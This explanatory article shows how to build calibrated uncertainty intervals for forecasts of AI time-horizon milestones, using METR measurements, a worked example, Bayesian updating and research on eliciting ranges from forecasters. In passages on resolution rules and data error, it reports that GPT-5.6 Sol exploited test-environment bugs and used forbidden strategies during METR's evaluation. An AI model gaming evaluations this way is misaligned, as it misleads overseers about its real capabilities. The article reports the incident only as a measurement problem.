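# Building calibrated uncertainty intervals for AI timeline forecasts from judged error components

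## What a total uncertainty interval is, and two ways to get one

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. They come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets and extrapolated trends, and are usually reported as a single date. A single date doesn't show how far off it could be, so the forecaster also needs an interval, which consists of an early date, a late date and the probability that the event falls between them. A total interval accounts for every source of error the forecaster can name, including poor measurements, a wrong trend and the forecaster's own bad judgement.

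You can get such an interval from formal Bayesian statistics, or by judging each source of error separately and combining the results by calculation. Most of the evidence on how well the second method works comes from fields other than AI, because few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

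### What makes an interval good

A credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, a railway planner might give 1 March to 30 September as a 90% credible interval for the delivery of a new train. Usually, this means the planner puts a 5% probability on delivery before 1 March and 5% on delivery after 30 September.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the hit rate. If the planner is well calibrated and gives twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen will contain the true value. Calibration is a property of the whole series, so a single hit or miss is almost no evidence either way. Even a perfectly calibrated planner's 90% intervals miss one time in ten.

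Calibration is easy to achieve with uninformative intervals. A forecaster could answer "between tomorrow and the year 3000" nine times out of ten, give an absurd range the tenth time, and score exactly 90%. Intervals should therefore also be sharp, which means narrow. If two forecasters are both well calibrated, and one gives 90% intervals that average four years while the other's average nine, the first forecaster's intervals are sharper and more useful.

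Overprecision means giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability. If a forecaster gives twenty 90% intervals and only eleven contain the true value, the hit rate is 55%, with nine misses instead of the expected two.

### Fixing the milestone

An interval around a vague event is not very useful, because the forecaster and reader may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues give an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". That 69-year gap is about five times as large as the change in the median for high-level machine intelligence since the previous year's survey, which was 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

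Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in two ways that do not quite fit together. In their summary, full automation is a later event, because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. In their chapter on methods, the gap is a framing effect, an example of how wording sways respondents. Their own definition of high-level machine intelligence also wavers, between machines that outperform humans at every task and machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The second bar is much lower. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked it, which may have something to do with this.)

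It may also be unclear at what stage the event counts as having happened. An AI system may first exist inside the company that built it, then enter wide use, then change the economy. The review points out that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Widening the interval does not solve any of this, because a range from 2047 to 2116 that covers both survey questions answers neither. The forecaster has to choose the event before estimating how wrong the date could be.

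### The time horizon

Some milestones are easier to define than general intelligence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person from a second to about 30 hours.

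To get a task's length, METR has skilled people attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. The curve gives the probability p that the system succeeds at a task that takes a human t hours:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log H − log t)))

The probability falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones, and b sets how steeply. At t = H the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so H is the system's 50% time horizon. The horizons of the best systems lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so their doubling time is roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

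Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans. An AI system with a two-hour time horizon usually needs far less than two hours for a task it completes, and it won't necessarily complete every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of ongoing measurements, reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

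### The worked example

The following example illustrates the arithmetic, and the date it yields is not a recommendation. The milestone is the first AI system with a 50% time horizon of one working year, taken as 2,000 hours. (Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours to a working month, which gives nearly the same figure.) The example starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, and rounds its time horizon to 12 hours. It uses a doubling time of 131 days, the estimate METR (2026) published in January for systems released since 2023, measured on Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks.

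Doublings needed = log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.38

Waiting time = 7.38 × 131 days = 967 days

Counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.6, that is late September 2028.

The same formula shows how much the forecast depends on the definition of the milestone. If a new definition makes every horizon shorter by a factor of f, reaching the milestone takes log₂ f more doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter than at 50%, so a milestone set at 80% would arrive 2.3 doublings, or ten months, later. The kind of task matters more. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's lead authors put horizons on visual computer-use tasks at 40 to 100 times below those on software tasks. With an unchanged doubling time, that adds roughly 1.9 to 2.4 years.

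Using data released by OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on the companies' real internal work are far shorter than on benchmarks, and that at OpenAI they have also grown more slowly than the trend predicts. If he is right, a working-year milestone for real research lies well beyond 2028. The milestone in the example concerns only self-contained tasks of the kind METR uses, not real research.

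There are also newer measurements than the February starting point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. This second-hand figure for Astra is fairly close to the example's trend line, which reaches 40 hours in September 2026. The example keeps the older start because its 12-hour starting value and 131-day doubling time come from the same set of tasks, and mixing old and new measurements would add a discrepancy unrelated to AI progress.

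### How the forecast could resolve

METR could not have observed this milestone with the tasks used in the example. METR marks any Time Horizon 1.1 measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and 2,000 hours is 125 times that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update includes much longer tasks. But to place a system at 2,000 hours with any confidence, METR would need tasks both shorter and longer than that, some of which would take a skilled person more than a year. Someone would have to time people on these tasks or, more likely, estimate the times. METR had measured human times for five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

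It is also unclear what a one-year horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. The METR author asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone, and concludes that there is no right answer based on the existing tasks.

So an AI system could pass the milestone without anyone being able to show it, or the proof could arrive many months later. The forecaster should therefore write down a resolution rule with the milestone. In the example, the milestone date is the release date of the first AI system to which METR, or a successor named in advance, assigns a 50% time horizon of at least 2,000 hours on a set of tasks that it considers reliable at that length. If no such set exists, the forecast stays open and counts as neither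 a hit nor a miss.

The rule also has to cover cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies more often than any public system METR had run on the same test software. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the runs in which it cheated. The example counts these runs as failures. Another forecaster could treat them differently, as long as they decide how before the result is known.

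Nearer points on the same line are easier to check. The example's trend reaches a working month, 167 hours, in June 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used what they called a naive extrapolation to predict that the horizon would exceed one month between late 2028 and early 2031. If the newer trend holds, it will do so more than a year before that range begins.

### Bayesian updating

The remaining step is to put a range around the 967 days. Bayesian updating starts from a prior distribution, which is the probability the forecaster gives each possible outcome before seeing the data. The forecaster multiplies each probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if that outcome were true, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution.

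Take a forecaster who considers only two doubling times, four months and seven months, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Over the following year the best measured time horizon goes through 2.5 doublings. A four-month doubling time predicts 3 doublings in a year and a seven-month one predicts 1.71. Assume that measurement noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The likelihoods are then in the ratio 0.707 to 0.424, and

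P(four months | data) = (0.5 × 0.707) / (0.5 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.424) = 0.625

If the assumed standard deviation is 0.3 instead, the same prior and data give an answer of 0.885, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. A full analysis would use a continuous range of doubling times and convert the posterior into dates. The 5th and 95th percentiles of those dates would bound a 90% credible interval, which would depend on the assumed noise in the same way.

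### Component elicitation

In component elicitation, the forecaster gives a separate range for each source of error, and a calculation fixed in advance combines the ranges into the total interval. For example, the forecaster might be asked, "How far off could the date be if only the measurements were at fault?" Holistic elicitation instead asks directly for one range for the date. Component elicitation doesn't multiply a prior by a likelihood, but the total interval it produces is still a credible interval, meaning that it states what the forecaster believes. Under some conditions it matches the Bayesian interval.

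The main reason to prefer it is that the likelihood is hard to specify. Forecasters don't agree on how noisy time horizons are, or on how strongly the errors for different AI systems are correlated because METR tested them on the same tasks. There is also little data. METR's January release covered 14 AI systems, only 11 of which had been the best available. And the milestone happens only once, so forecasters can't observe how often it falls in a given year.

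The last two points are weaker than they look, because a Bayesian can assign a probability to a single event and can work with few data, though the posterior then stays close to the prior. In that case most of the answer still comes from judgement, expressed as a prior over slopes and variances, and few people have reliable intuitions about those. In component elicitation, forecasters state that judgement in terms of the date, which makes it easier to argue with. However, the procedure has no built-in rule for learning from new data, and its arithmetic doesn't prevent a forecaster from making every range too narrow.

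### Three kinds of error and their borders

The combination only works if each doubt enters once, so the components need firm borders.

Data error comes from noisy, sparse or unrepresentative measurements. Model error comes from choosing the wrong trend, structure or assumptions for the forecasting model, which is the trend or simulation that produces the date. Expert error is the error left in the forecaster's own judgements after counting the other two.

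In most borderline cases, asking whether better measurements would remove the error helps separate data error from model error. The sampling error of a fitted slope is data error, because it would shrink to nothing with unlimited noiseless tests. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days around the 131-day doubling time belongs in this category. Error from the choice of years to fit is model error, because even with perfect measurements a forecaster would not know which stretch of the past the future will resemble. METR gets a doubling time of 196 days from the series since 2019, 131 from systems since 2023 and 89 from those since 2024.

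So is the choice of curve. The example assumes that every doubling takes equally long, whether the time horizon is 12 hours or 1,000. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is some reason to doubt that doublings take equally long at longer horizons.

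| Doubt about the worked example | Where it counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 12-hour starting value is too high or too low | Data error | More test tasks would correct it |
| Most long tasks have estimated human times | Data error | Timing people on them would correct it |
| New laws or a chip shortage slow AI development | Model error | The trend assumes that past conditions continue |
| The forecaster habitually gives ranges that are too narrow | Expert error | It remains when data and trend are accounted for |
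| METR's tasks do not resemble real jobs | Nowhere | The milestone refers to METR's kind of task |

Expert error, the third component, is the easiest to count twice. If a forecaster widens her range for the slope because she mistrusts it, the range already includes part of her expert error. She should either keep the range the evidence suggests and count her mistrust as expert error, or widen the range and make the expert error component smaller.

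### Errors as proportions of the waiting time

Stating each error as a proportion works better than stating it in days or years, because the waiting time until the central date is the number of doublings times the doubling time. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the forecaster assumed, the waiting time is also 20% longer, whatever its length. In the example, that means 1,160 days instead of 967. For a milestone six months away, the same error would add about five weeks.

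An error stated in days can also put impossible dates in the range. For example, 967 ± 1,000 days begins before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, when the milestone had plainly not happened. An error of a factor of two either way gives a range of 484 to 1,934 days, or June 2027 to May 2031. This kind of range cannot go below zero, and it extends further on the late side than on the early side.

The convenient way to handle factors is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

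ln(waiting time) = ln(number of doublings) + ln(doubling time)

On this scale, the example's central value is ln 967 = 6.87, and a factor of two in either direction is a step of 0.69. Errors that are not expressed as proportions of the waiting time need converting first. If the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours rather than 12, the forecast needs one more doubling. This 50% error in the starting value adds 131 days and multiplies the waiting time by 1.14, a step of only 0.13 on the logarithmic scale.

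## How to ask a forecaster for a range

The width of a forecaster's range for each component depends partly on how the question is worded. Most experiments on wording have asked about trivia, weather, sport or other people's preferences, and a few have tested experts in ecology and public health. None involved AI dates, so they are a better guide to which formats to avoid than to how often an AI forecaster's ranges will contain the true value.

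### Asking directly for a 90% range

The obvious question, "Between which two dates are you 90% sure the milestone will fall?", tends to produce ranges that are far too narrow. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), 334 people in Pittsburgh estimated when US presidents of the twentieth century were first elected. Each person gave direct 90% ranges for eight presidents. These ranges were 18 years wide on average and contained the right year 54% of the time.

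People seem to take little notice of the percentage when asked for a range. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments, mostly about how people set ranges for general-knowledge quantities. The ranges were about as wide whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. When people judged how likely a 90% range was to contain the truth, they sometimes answered 50% or less, and the hit rates were lower still. So a forecaster may give a "90% range" without believing it is 90% likely to contain the truth.

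If a forecaster's ranges stay about the same width whatever confidence level is requested, the errors will be large at 90% and smaller at lower levels. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, cite a 2007 experiment by Budescu and Du that fits this pattern. The 90% ranges were too narrow, the 70% ranges were about right and the 50% ranges were too wide.

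### Asking for each limit separately

The analyst can ask first for a date with only a 5% chance that the milestone comes earlier, and then separately for a date with only a 5% chance that it comes later. The two dates form a 90% range.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) tested the 80% version on questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Direct 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, compared with 57% for ranges built from two separate limits. They attribute the difference to people searching their memory twice, once for reasons the value might be low and once for reasons it might be high. The analyst can also ask for a middle value, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below. In one of their experiments, asking for this value before, between or after the limits made no difference to the hit rate.

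Asking for the lower and upper limits in two separate questions does not always help. Haran and colleagues had 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. Direct 90% ranges and ranges built from separate limits both contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. The ranges built from separate limits were wider on average (33°F versus 24°F), but a few extreme answers accounted for much of the difference.

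Teigen and Jørgensen suggest asking which values a person would exclude. Their experiments indicate that people give wider ranges when they name "improbable" upper and lower values than when they name a range that should include the truth.

### Letting the forecaster state the confidence

If people choose the width first and pay little attention to the percentage, the analyst can let them supply the percentage afterwards. In the four-step format, the expert gives the lowest and highest realistic values and a best estimate, then states how likely the truth is to lie between the lowest and highest. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared this with a three-point format, in which the analyst sets the confidence level in advance.

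Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies. Two asked 21 and then 24 experts in epidemiology and public health to predict rates of infectious disease, and one asked 34 ecologists and biologists to predict populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. The researchers describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier research, though the earlier studies had different people and questions. In two of the studies, the four-step format did better than the three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to nothing. Still, experts making predictions in their own fields are closer to AI forecasters than students recalling dates are.

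The four-step format puts the best estimate after the limits, on the theory that people who start from a best estimate stay too close to it. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments, with 550 people in the final analysis. Every question had a percentage as its answer, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some people gave their best estimate first and others gave it last, but the order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, the stated confidence or the calibration.

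This is mildly reassuring for component elicitation, where the forecaster usually knows the central date before giving any range. (The people in the experiments started from their own guesses, however, and a date from a fitted trend may have a stronger pull.)

Mandel and colleagues also found that people often answer incoherently. In the first two experiments, only about 75% of the answer sets were complete and had the best estimate within the range. The researchers raised this to 89% by adding reminders to the answer pages and making other changes to the procedure.

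### Rescaling the answer to a standard level

Forecasters who choose their own confidence will choose different levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges before combining them. Let L be the lowest value, U the highest, B the best estimate, C the stated confidence and S the level the analyst wants. Mandel and colleagues used these formulas:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S / C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S / C

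The formulas stretch each side of the range in proportion to the probability. This scaling is correct if the probability is spread evenly on each side of the best estimate, though one side may be longer than the other. It also implies hard outer limits, because setting S to 100% gives a range that the true value cannot fall outside.

Suppose a forecaster in the worked example gives 484 days as the shortest realistic waiting time, 967 as the best estimate and 1,934 as the longest, and is 70% confident that the true wait falls within that range. The formulas widen this to a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286.

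The analyst can apply the formulas to L, B and U in days, or to their logarithms, which rules out impossible dates. With logarithms, the forecaster's factor of two in each direction becomes a factor of 2^1.286 = 2.44.

A normal curve on the logarithmic scale gives a wider range. Its central 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and its central 70% extends 1.036. To convert a 70% range to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the logarithmic distances from the middle by 1.645 / 1.036 = 1.587, which turns the factor of two into a factor of about three.

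| Rescaling rule | 90% range for the waiting time | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, in days | 346 to 2,210 days | January 2027 to February 2032 |
| Even spread, in logarithms | 397 to 2,358 days | March 2027 to July 2032 |
| Normal curve, in logarithms | 322 to 2,905 days | December 2026 to January 2034 |

The late limit varies by almost two years between rows, although the forecaster gave the same four answers in each. The normal curve on the logarithmic scale is the better choice for AI dates because an even spread rules out long delays. Even on the logarithmic scale, an even spread would give the milestone no chance of arriving after March 2033, which the forecaster never claimed.

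The choice matters less when the stated confidence is close to 90%. Haran and colleagues describe an earlier method by Winman, Hansson and Juslin that removes the need for rescaling. The analyst shows the forecaster a range, asks for its probability, and then widens or narrows the range until the forecaster gives the desired probability.

Rescaling doesn't correct overprecision, because it treats the forecaster's stated confidence as accurate. After Mandel and colleagues rescaled everyone's ranges to 80%, the hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%. Average stated confidence was about 74%, so the formulas widened a typical range by 8%, where a normal curve would have widened it by 14%. If the errors followed a normal curve, the rescaled ranges would have had to be about 37% wider still to raise the hit rate from 65% to 80%. The forecaster's track record is a better basis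 for that correction than a different formula.

### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues proposed a format called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The analyst divides all possible outcomes into bins, such as one for each calendar year plus one for everything later, and the forecaster assigns the bins probabilities that sum to 100%. To get a 90% range, a program starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary.

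In the Pittsburgh temperature experiment, 90% ranges from bins contained the true temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for direct ranges. In an online experiment with 116 people forecasting the temperature in Washington, DC, the hit rates were 74% for ranges from bins and 29% for direct ranges. For the presidents, they were 77% and 54%, and the ranges from bins were 36 years wide, twice the width of the direct ranges.

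The temperature results are weaker evidence than they seem because everyone in each experiment was forecasting nearly the same thing. The actual temperatures fell between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington. One unusual week could have made almost everyone miss. The experiment on presidents had 16 different answers, so its result is more convincing.

The width of the bins also affects the range people give. In the Washington experiment, people with twenty bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, and people with ten wider bins used 4.2. People with twenty bins used more of them, but not enough to make up for the narrower bins, so their ranges were narrower. An AI forecaster could likewise give a narrower range with quarterly bins than with yearly ones.

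Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that filling in bins makes people less confident. They suspect that some people put probability in bins they consider impossible because the bins are there. To test whether confidence changed, they ran ten studies in which people made a prediction and then rated how likely it was to be accurate. Only some of the people filled in bins.

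In the second study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They came within five points 38% of the time but on average put the chance of doing so at about 60%. Fans who filled in bins were about four percentage points more confident than fans who gave neither bins nor a range. In a third study, 1,816 people predicted other people's preferences, and bins raised confidence by a similar amount whether they came before or after the prediction. Bins made no difference in some of the other studies. Yet in most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare widths, the ranges from bins were wider than the ranges people gave directly.

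The two sets of results are compatible. An analyst who only wants more ranges to contain the true answer may benefit from the extra width, whatever its cause. But if some of that width comes from the layout of the bins, there is no reason to expect it to be right for a new question, especially one about an AI date, which has no natural last bin.

Bins also don't remove all overconfidence. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, used them in three experiments on everyday quantities such as commuting times and house prices. People's answers roughly matched how much these quantities actually vary, but were still too narrow because people did not add enough spread for their own ignorance of the true distribution, even though they were aware of it. In component elicitation, the forecaster estimates that ignorance separately, as part of expert error,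 but the estimate can still be too small.

### Years and probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters' answers imply different dates for high-level machine intelligence depending on whether they are asked how likely it is to exist by 2040 or in what year that probability will reach 50%. Both questions concern the same beliefs, so a consistent respondent's answers would agree.

In discussing the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move estimates by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. This figure covers framing effects in general, so the difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities may account for only part of it. Still, the upper end is larger than the change between the previous survey and this one, in which the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Comparing two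 surveys with different wordings could therefore suggest a change of opinion where there was none.

An analyst can ask the same forecaster for the date by which the milestone is 50% likely and for the probability that it happens by a given date. If she answers late September 2028 to the first question, she should give a probability of about 50% for that date. If she says 30%, she has to revise one of the answers before the analyst uses either.

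### A question script

The following script uses the four-step format, which has some support from experts and doesn't depend on a layout of bins. It adds a question about the dates outside the range. The analyst states the milestone and the central date, and then goes through the questions once for each component, starting with the matching instruction:

- Data error: "Assume that the trend is right and will continue. Only the measurements may be wrong."
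- Model error: "Assume that the measurements are perfect. Only the choice of trend or its assumptions may be wrong."
- Expert error: "Set aside the errors you have already counted in the measurements and the trend. Only your remaining judgements may be wrong."

The questions are the same each time:

1. What is the earliest date that you could realistically get from this source of error alone?
2. What is the latest?
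3. What is your best estimate?
4. How likely is it, from 50% to 100%, that the correct date lies between the earliest and the latest?
5. How likely is it that the correct date is before the earliest? And after the latest?

The best estimate must lie within the range, and the three probabilities in the last two answers must sum to 100%. If either check fails, the forecaster revises the answers. The analyst then converts each date into a waiting time, divides it by the central 967 days to get a factor, and rescales the range on the logarithmic scale to cover 90% probability.

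## Judging the error in the data

To judge the data error, the forecaster follows the script and supposes that only the measurements are wrong. For time horizons, she has more than intuition to rely on, because METR has published estimates of many of the errors in its data. Her main job is to find out which errors those estimates cover and to convert the estimates into waiting time.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

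METR's tasks are a small sample of the software tasks it could have written, and a different sample would have given different time horizons. METR can't write hundreds of new tasks to see how much the results would change, so it estimates this by resampling the tasks it has, a method called the bootstrap.

The 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 fall into 79 families of similar tasks. A program draws 79 families at random with replacement. Within each family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws from the AI system's attempts (usually eight). It then fits a time horizon to the resulting sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

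The program draws whole families first because tasks in a family resemble each other. If it drew tasks one at a time, it would treat twenty variants of one problem as twenty independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 2.2 either way. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That upper limit is over four times the estimate because METR has few tasks long enough to rule out high values. One of the original paper's lead authors, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

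The same method gives the error in the trend. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 sets of results and fitted a trend line to each. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

This kind of interval reflects uncertainty only from what the analyst resampled. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a working year, the milestone in the worked example. It resamples the AI systems but not the tasks, so its bands leave out what METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

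### The 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the errors in their data could shift the forecast date for the best AI system to reach a time horizon of one working month. For each row of the analysis, they randomly changed the data 10,000 times and recorded the date the trend line gave each time.

| Row | What Kwa and colleagues varied |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the set |
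| Runs | Which of the AI systems' attempts count |
| AI systems | Which systems the trend line is fitted to |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of settings for the curve fitting |
| Human times | Every task's length, multiplied by a random factor based on the spread of real timings |
| Overall | All of the above together |
| 2024–2025 only | The same, using only systems from those years |

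According to the first version of the paper, resampling tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty, and noise in the human times had little effect.

Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029 (late 2029 in the first version). In the current version, they start the interval in mid-2028 but end it in mid-2031 in the introduction and in mid-2030 in the summary. Only the mid-2030 end date fits a width of two years.

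They warn that the analysis leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and from the difference between test tasks and real work. The two-year range therefore covers only the smaller part of the error.

The forecast is now mostly of historical interest. The best system in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Less than a year after its release, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while growth from o3's figure at a doubling time of 207 days would have reached only about five hours. When METR refitted the whole series since 2019 on Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 196 days, well inside the 2025 interval, though this isn't an independent test because many of the tasks and systems were the same. The doubling time for systems since 2023 was 131 days, far outside the interval. Resampling gave a reasonable range for the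 slope of the full series, but it didn't cover the choice of which part of the series to extrapolate, which is a source of model error.

### How wrong one time horizon can be

In a March 2026 note on the main sources of uncertainty in its time horizons, METR ranks the choice of tasks as the most important. The roughly 230 tasks range from one second to 30 hours in length, and they also differ in topic and in how well defined they are. The kind of task that happens to be common at a given length therefore strongly influences the estimated horizon. METR estimates that the effect is often a factor of two in either direction.

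About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so an AI system might have seen them in training. For most systems, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from four machine-learning engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

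The bootstrap also treats every task's length as exact, but the lengths contain error. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. It also checked its researchers' estimates on tasks where a researcher had guessed the length before anyone was timed, and about 80% were within a factor of four.

Averaging several timings of a task reduces the noise. METR describes the error in a single timing as normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The geometric mean of n timings has a standard deviation of 0.78 / √n, so four successful timings reduce it to 0.39, and 80% of such means are off by a factor of 1.65 or less. But Nguyen and Fithian report in their reanalysis of METR's data that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, and the problem is worst for the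 long tasks.

Noise in the task lengths also biases the highest horizons upwards. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task that someone overestimated than a 30-hour task that someone underestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It concluded that the correction could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though for the best systems it couldn't rule out reductions anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

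| Change to the data | Effect on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Effect on the example's date |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of tasks | Up to a factor of two either way | 131 days earlier or later |
| No public tasks | 40% lower | 97 days later |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | 10–15% lower | 20–31 days later |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 25–40% lower | 54–97 days later |

The last column keeps the doubling time fixed at 131 days. The forecaster shouldn't add the rows up, because some of them overlap. Leaving out the public tasks is one way of drawing another sample, so the factor of two already covers it, and the cap and the noise correction are two attempts to measure the same bias.

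METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The example's 12-hour horizon includes the correction, but its doubling time of 131 days doesn't, because it dates from January. Comparing the first and last systems since 2023 suggests that the correction would raise the doubling time to 137 days at most, a small change compared with METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

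### Why a shared error hardly changes the slope

Forecasters can estimate the doubling time to within about 20%, even though a single horizon can be wrong by a factor of two, because the AI systems share much of their error. Tasks of the same human length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and METR gives every system the same tasks. If its four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the systems whose horizons depend on them get horizons that are too long.

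The measured horizon H of a system released on day d can be written as

log₂ H = a + d / D + s + e

where a is the level of the trend, D is the doubling time, s is an error that all systems share and e is an error peculiar to one system. Suppose s is 1, so that every measured horizon is twice the true one. Every point on the graph then moves up by the same distance and the fitted line moves up with them, but its slope, 1/D, stays as it was.

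A level error also shifts the forecast date less than a slope error does. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues started from o1, an OpenAI system with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumed a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, the horizon would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

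In the example, a shared error doesn't cancel out, because METR needs a new set of much longer tasks to measure the milestone, and there is no reason to expect the new set to be wrong in the same direction. The error would cancel completely if METR could measure the milestone with its present tasks, because the 2,000 hours at the end would then be wrong by the same factor as the 12 hours at the start.

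The error is also not shared equally across systems. The horizons of early systems depend mostly on short tasks, and those of recent systems mostly on long tasks. An error in only the long tasks therefore changes the trend line's slope as well as its height.

### Where the measurements run out

In June, METR (2026) reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the runs in which the system cheated. The last column of the table shows how long the example's forecast would take to reach 2,000 hours from each horizon.

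| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Waiting time at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 978 days |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 631 days |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Under 378 days |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three values robust. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems.

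The highest and lowest values are at least 600 days apart in waiting time. More resampling would not narrow this gap, because it comes from what METR counts as a success. The example's resolution rule already settles that question, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours still remains as data error.

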